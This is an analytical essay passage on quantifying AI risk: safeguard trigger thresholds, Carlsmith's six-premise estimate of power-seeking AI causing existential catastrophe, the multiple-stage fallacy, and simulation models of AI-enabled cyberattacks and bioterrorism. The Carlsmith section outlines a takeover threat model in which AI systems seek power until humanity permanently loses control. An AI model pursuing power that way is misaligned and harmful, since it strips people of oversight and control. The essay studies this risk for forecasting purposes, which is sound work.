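Many AI decisions don't involve a product at all. A developer runs several tests and turns on safeguards if the results look bad enough. Suppose there are five independent tests, each with a 10% chance of flagging a harmless model and an 80% chance of flagging a dangerous one. The outcome depends heavily on how many tests have to agree:

| Tests needed to trigger safeguards | Harmless models flagged | Dangerous models missed |
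|---|---|---|
| Any one | 41% | 0.03% |
| At least three | 0.9% | 6% |
| All five | 0.001% | 67% |

When a single alarm is enough to treat a model as dangerous, each test a developer adds raises the overall false-alarm rate, though more slowly than multiplying upper bounds inflates a risk estimate, and the rate can't exceed 100%. If the tests tend to make the same mistakes, the false-alarm rate falls back towards 10%, but the share of dangerous models missed rises towards 20%. Anthropic's rule of protecting any model whose danger it cannot rule out is somewhat like the case in the first row, because one worrying result may be enough to keep the question open.

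A trigger also limits the harm from overestimating risk. Once a model is over the threshold, an estimate that is 32 times too high leads to the same safeguards as one that is twice too high.

### Multiplying a risk away

A long chain can also make a risk look too small. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith built the best-known chain of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He estimated the probability that AI systems seeking power will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning one that permanently ruins humanity's prospects. He divided the question into six premises, and judged each on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

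| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI systems that plan, understand their situation and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% |
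| This grows until humanity permanently loses almost all its power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product of the probabilities is about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. This does not require a very different view of any single premise, because raising each of the first five probabilities by about a seventh is enough to double the product.

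When several probabilities are multiplied, someone who is a little too sceptical at every step can end up much further from the truth than someone who is a little too worried. Halving all six of Carlsmith's probabilities, for example, cuts the product 64-fold, to 0.08%, while moving each of them halfway to 1 raises it less than sixfold, to 29%.

Carlsmith warned that multiplying the probabilities of several premises can make the final estimate too low. People find it hard to imagine how their views would change if the earlier premises turned out to be true, so they may treat the premises as less connected than they are. They may also hesitate to call any premise nearly certain, so each added premise lowers the estimate. He also considered estimates from his premises to be lower bounds, because AI systems could seize power without all six being true.

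Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls this kind of error the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example is from 2015, when the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination and gave him a 50% chance at each, or less than 2% overall. When Trump had passed four of them, the same reasoning implied a 25% chance of winning, but prediction markets put it at about 75%. According to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, the market price could have meant an 80% chance of getting enough delegates and a 90% chance of then surviving the convention. Without a market, many people would have thought those figures overconfident.

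Yudkowsky identified three mistakes. The first is multiplying the probabilities people would give each stage today, instead of the ones they would give after seeing the earlier stages succeed. The second is refusing to give any stage a very high probability, and the third is forgetting that the outcome could come about in other ways. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, he advised people not to use this style of reasoning at all. Jeff Kaufman quoted the first point in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), a response to Yudkowsky, who had called Kaufman's multi-stage estimate about cryonics an egregious case of the fallacy.

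That advice goes too far. Multiplying conditional probabilities is mathematically correct, and writing out the chain lets critics identify the number they dispute. Silver's forecast is a single example, chosen because it failed, so it can't show how often chains mislead. Listing routes can also exaggerate a risk, just as listing stages can understate it. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance that at least one occurs, so someone reluctant to give any route less than 10% can make almost anything look likely.

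Other critics think the chain gives too high a figure because a premise is weak. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for AI risk needs a strong version of the instrumental convergence thesis, and that the leading defences of the thesis do not establish one. The thesis is that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek power, because power is useful for almost any goal. A reader who halved the probabilities of Carlsmith's third and fourth premises because of Thorstad's objection would get an overall probability of 1.3%.

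Asking directly for the overall risk, instead of estimating each stage, doesn't settle how large it is either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 1,321 AI researchers. The median was 5%, the mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0 to 70%.

### How the numerical models handle uncertainty

Since 2025, several groups have published numerical models of AI misuse. They give distributions for their inputs and combine those distributions by simulation, which avoids compounding upper bounds.

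In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to state espionage, for the research organisation SaferAI. They multiplied the number of attackers, the number of attacks each makes in a year, the probability that an attack succeeds and the damage it does. They calculated the probability of success by multiplying the probabilities of separate steps, such as getting into a network and moving around inside it. Experts estimated the probability of each step assuming the previous one had worked, as Yudkowsky recommends.

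Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the inputs for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For each input, they gave the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. They then discussed and revised their answers. Each expert gave 50 sets of estimates, covering ten inputs at five levels of AI ability. For the other scenarios, Murray and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different experts. Each run of the simulation took all its inputs from a single expert, so an expert who was pessimistic about everything stayed pessimistic throughout the chain.

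Some of the model's assumptions are still cautious. It assumes that attackers can use all of an AI system's capabilities, and it leaves out any new defences.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of late 2025 raised the expected damage. For the ransomware scenario, the human experts' estimates of the increase were much larger than the language model's, sometimes more than ten times larger. Their probabilities for the steps differed by only 6% on average, but the language model's figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. This fits the arithmetic, since quantities, unlike probabilities, can exceed 1, so estimates of them can differ more. Murray and colleagues advised against using their exact figures for decisions.

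In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the estimated risk fell. One reason was that the language model expected AI tools to get in the way of skilled attackers. The other was a statistical side effect. For quantities, the simulation calculates the mean as:

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

Overconfidence can make a risk look smaller by narrowing the range of an estimate. If the most likely number of attackers is 100 and the range is 10 to 1,000, the mean is 235. If the range is 50 to 150, the mean is 100. The language model often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original data, which lowered the expected damage even where its best guess had not changed.

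Language models also agree with each other more than people do. Their estimates of existential risk from AI had a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points, compared with 23 for the researchers. The models learn from much of the same text, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

The model in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) shows how much stacking cautious assumptions would matter. Righetti, who works at the non-profit research organisation GovAI, estimated the chance that an individual or very small group deliberately causes an epidemic. The model multiplies the number of people with enough training and money by the shares who could succeed in a laboratory, succeed in practice and want to try. It then multiplies by the chance that an attack spreads and by the number of deaths. Without further AI help, the central estimate of the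 chance of such an epidemic is 0.15% a year, with a 90% range of 0.02% to 1.4%.

Multiplying the upper ends of Righetti's ranges for how many people could carry out an attack, how many would try and how often an attack would spread would give about 13% a year. That is roughly nine times the simulated 95th percentile and nearly 90 times the central estimate. None of Dawoud and Purucker's 16 ratios for waste sites was that high. The fact that probabilities cannot exceed 1 does not limit the compounding here, because the share of people who would try is below one in a million and uncertain by a factor of ten or more. Cautious AI assumptions can therefore compound at least as strongly as chemical ones, but Righetti avoided the problem by using a simulation.

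Righetti then supposed that a future AI system helped an extra 10% of science graduates complete the laboratory work and helped people plan. Without new safeguards, the risk rose sevenfold, to about 1% a year, with a range of 0.15% to 13%. Part of the increase came from assuming that more people would try if they expected to succeed. Among science graduates, expected deaths stayed below 33,000 a year when either ability or willingness rose alone, but could exceed 100,000 when both rose. If AI does increase both, using high values for both is accurate rather than doubly cautious.

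Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the model and gave their own figures. Their median estimate rose from 0.1% to 0.6%. In an earlier survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, other specialists forecast the final outcome directly. They put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI gained certain abilities. The two methods give roughly similar results, although they define the event differently. They are not independent, because Righetti set some of the model's inputs using answers from that survey.

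The increases are smaller in GovAI's later work on hacking. For *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (July 2026), GovAI asked experts what would happen if AI that could help build destructive worms became widely available. Their median estimate of the chance of an attack costing at least $10 billion that year roughly tripled, and expected annual damage rose two- to fivefold.

### What can be checked

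Researchers have no record of catastrophic AI misuse comparable to their evidence on chemicals, which they can gather by measuring the solvent in a well, counting tumours in rats and following exposed workers for decades. Jackson and colleagues point out that nobody can validate a risk model without outcomes to compare it with, and that the purpose of the model is to prevent those outcomes. Even for ordinary hacking, incident records rarely show whether the attackers used AI. As more attackers adopt it, researchers are also losing the comparison group of attackers who don't.

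Righetti notes that nobody has yet caused an epidemic through deliberate terrorism. If the annual chance were 13%, as in the stacked estimate, there would be about a 3% chance of going 25 years without one. At 1.4% a year that chance would be about 70%, and at 0.15% about 96%. The record is therefore evidence against the stacked estimate, but it doesn't distinguish between the other two. It is also a weaker guide to the future if technology is making attacks easier.

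The trial with 153 novices is the closest thing to an animal test or a worker study. Parry, Williams and colleagues compared three groups' predictions of its result in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, expected 16% of novices with AI help to complete the core tasks, and the virologists expected 40%. About 5% did. The groups were small, but this is some reason to doubt that subject expertise prevents exaggeration.

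After the forecasters learned the result, their median estimate for the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell only slightly, from 0.3% to 0.2%. If all of the risk came from novices completing a single chain of stages, correcting a fivefold overestimate at one stage should have cut the total to a fifth.

The forecasters' answers to hypothetical questions suggest why it didn't. They put the outbreak risk at 0.3% if 5% of novices with AI succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did and 1.3% if half did. Extending the roughly straight line through these figures gives a risk of about 0.2% if no novices succeeded. The forecasters apparently attributed most of the current risk to other causes, which could include skilled attackers and laboratory accidents. If they are right, exaggerating what novices can do inflates less than half of the total risk.

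### The cost of each mistake

Righetti valued the extra 12,000 expected deaths a year in the AI scenario at about $100 billion. A safeguard that prevented half of them would be worth up to $50 billion a year in expectation. If the estimate were ten times too high, that would fall to $5 billion. A tenfold exaggeration would therefore change the decision only if the safeguard cost between $5 billion and $50 billion a year. Filtering a narrow set of biology questions may well cost less than $5 billion, but withholding a widely used model for a year could cost much more. Righetti did not estimate the value of the useful work that safeguards would block.

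The value of the safeguard also depends on the worst cases. In most of the sources Righetti compared, an epidemic kills an average of 1 million to 4.5 million people. Leaving out epidemics with more than 100 million deaths lowers the average to between 400,000 and 1.1 million. Much of the expected harm therefore comes from events so rare that there is little data on them.

A needless restriction is usually easier to undo than a missed catastrophe. Anthropic was able to loosen its biology filters, for example, but OpenAI cannot take back gpt-oss. This justifies extra caution while developers wait for evidence, but it is a weaker argument for restrictions they renew with every release without checking whether they were needed.

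Restrictions can also increase the danger they are meant to reduce. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* notes that AI can greatly strengthen defenders, so its overall effect on cybercrime could be beneficial. The experts in the worm study disagreed about which policies on releasing and safeguarding models would reduce the risk most. Murray and colleagues left new defences out of their model because they expected attackers to adopt AI faster. This omission is cautious when estimating damage, but a government using the model to decide whether to restrict an AI system would be ignoring the protection defenders would lose.
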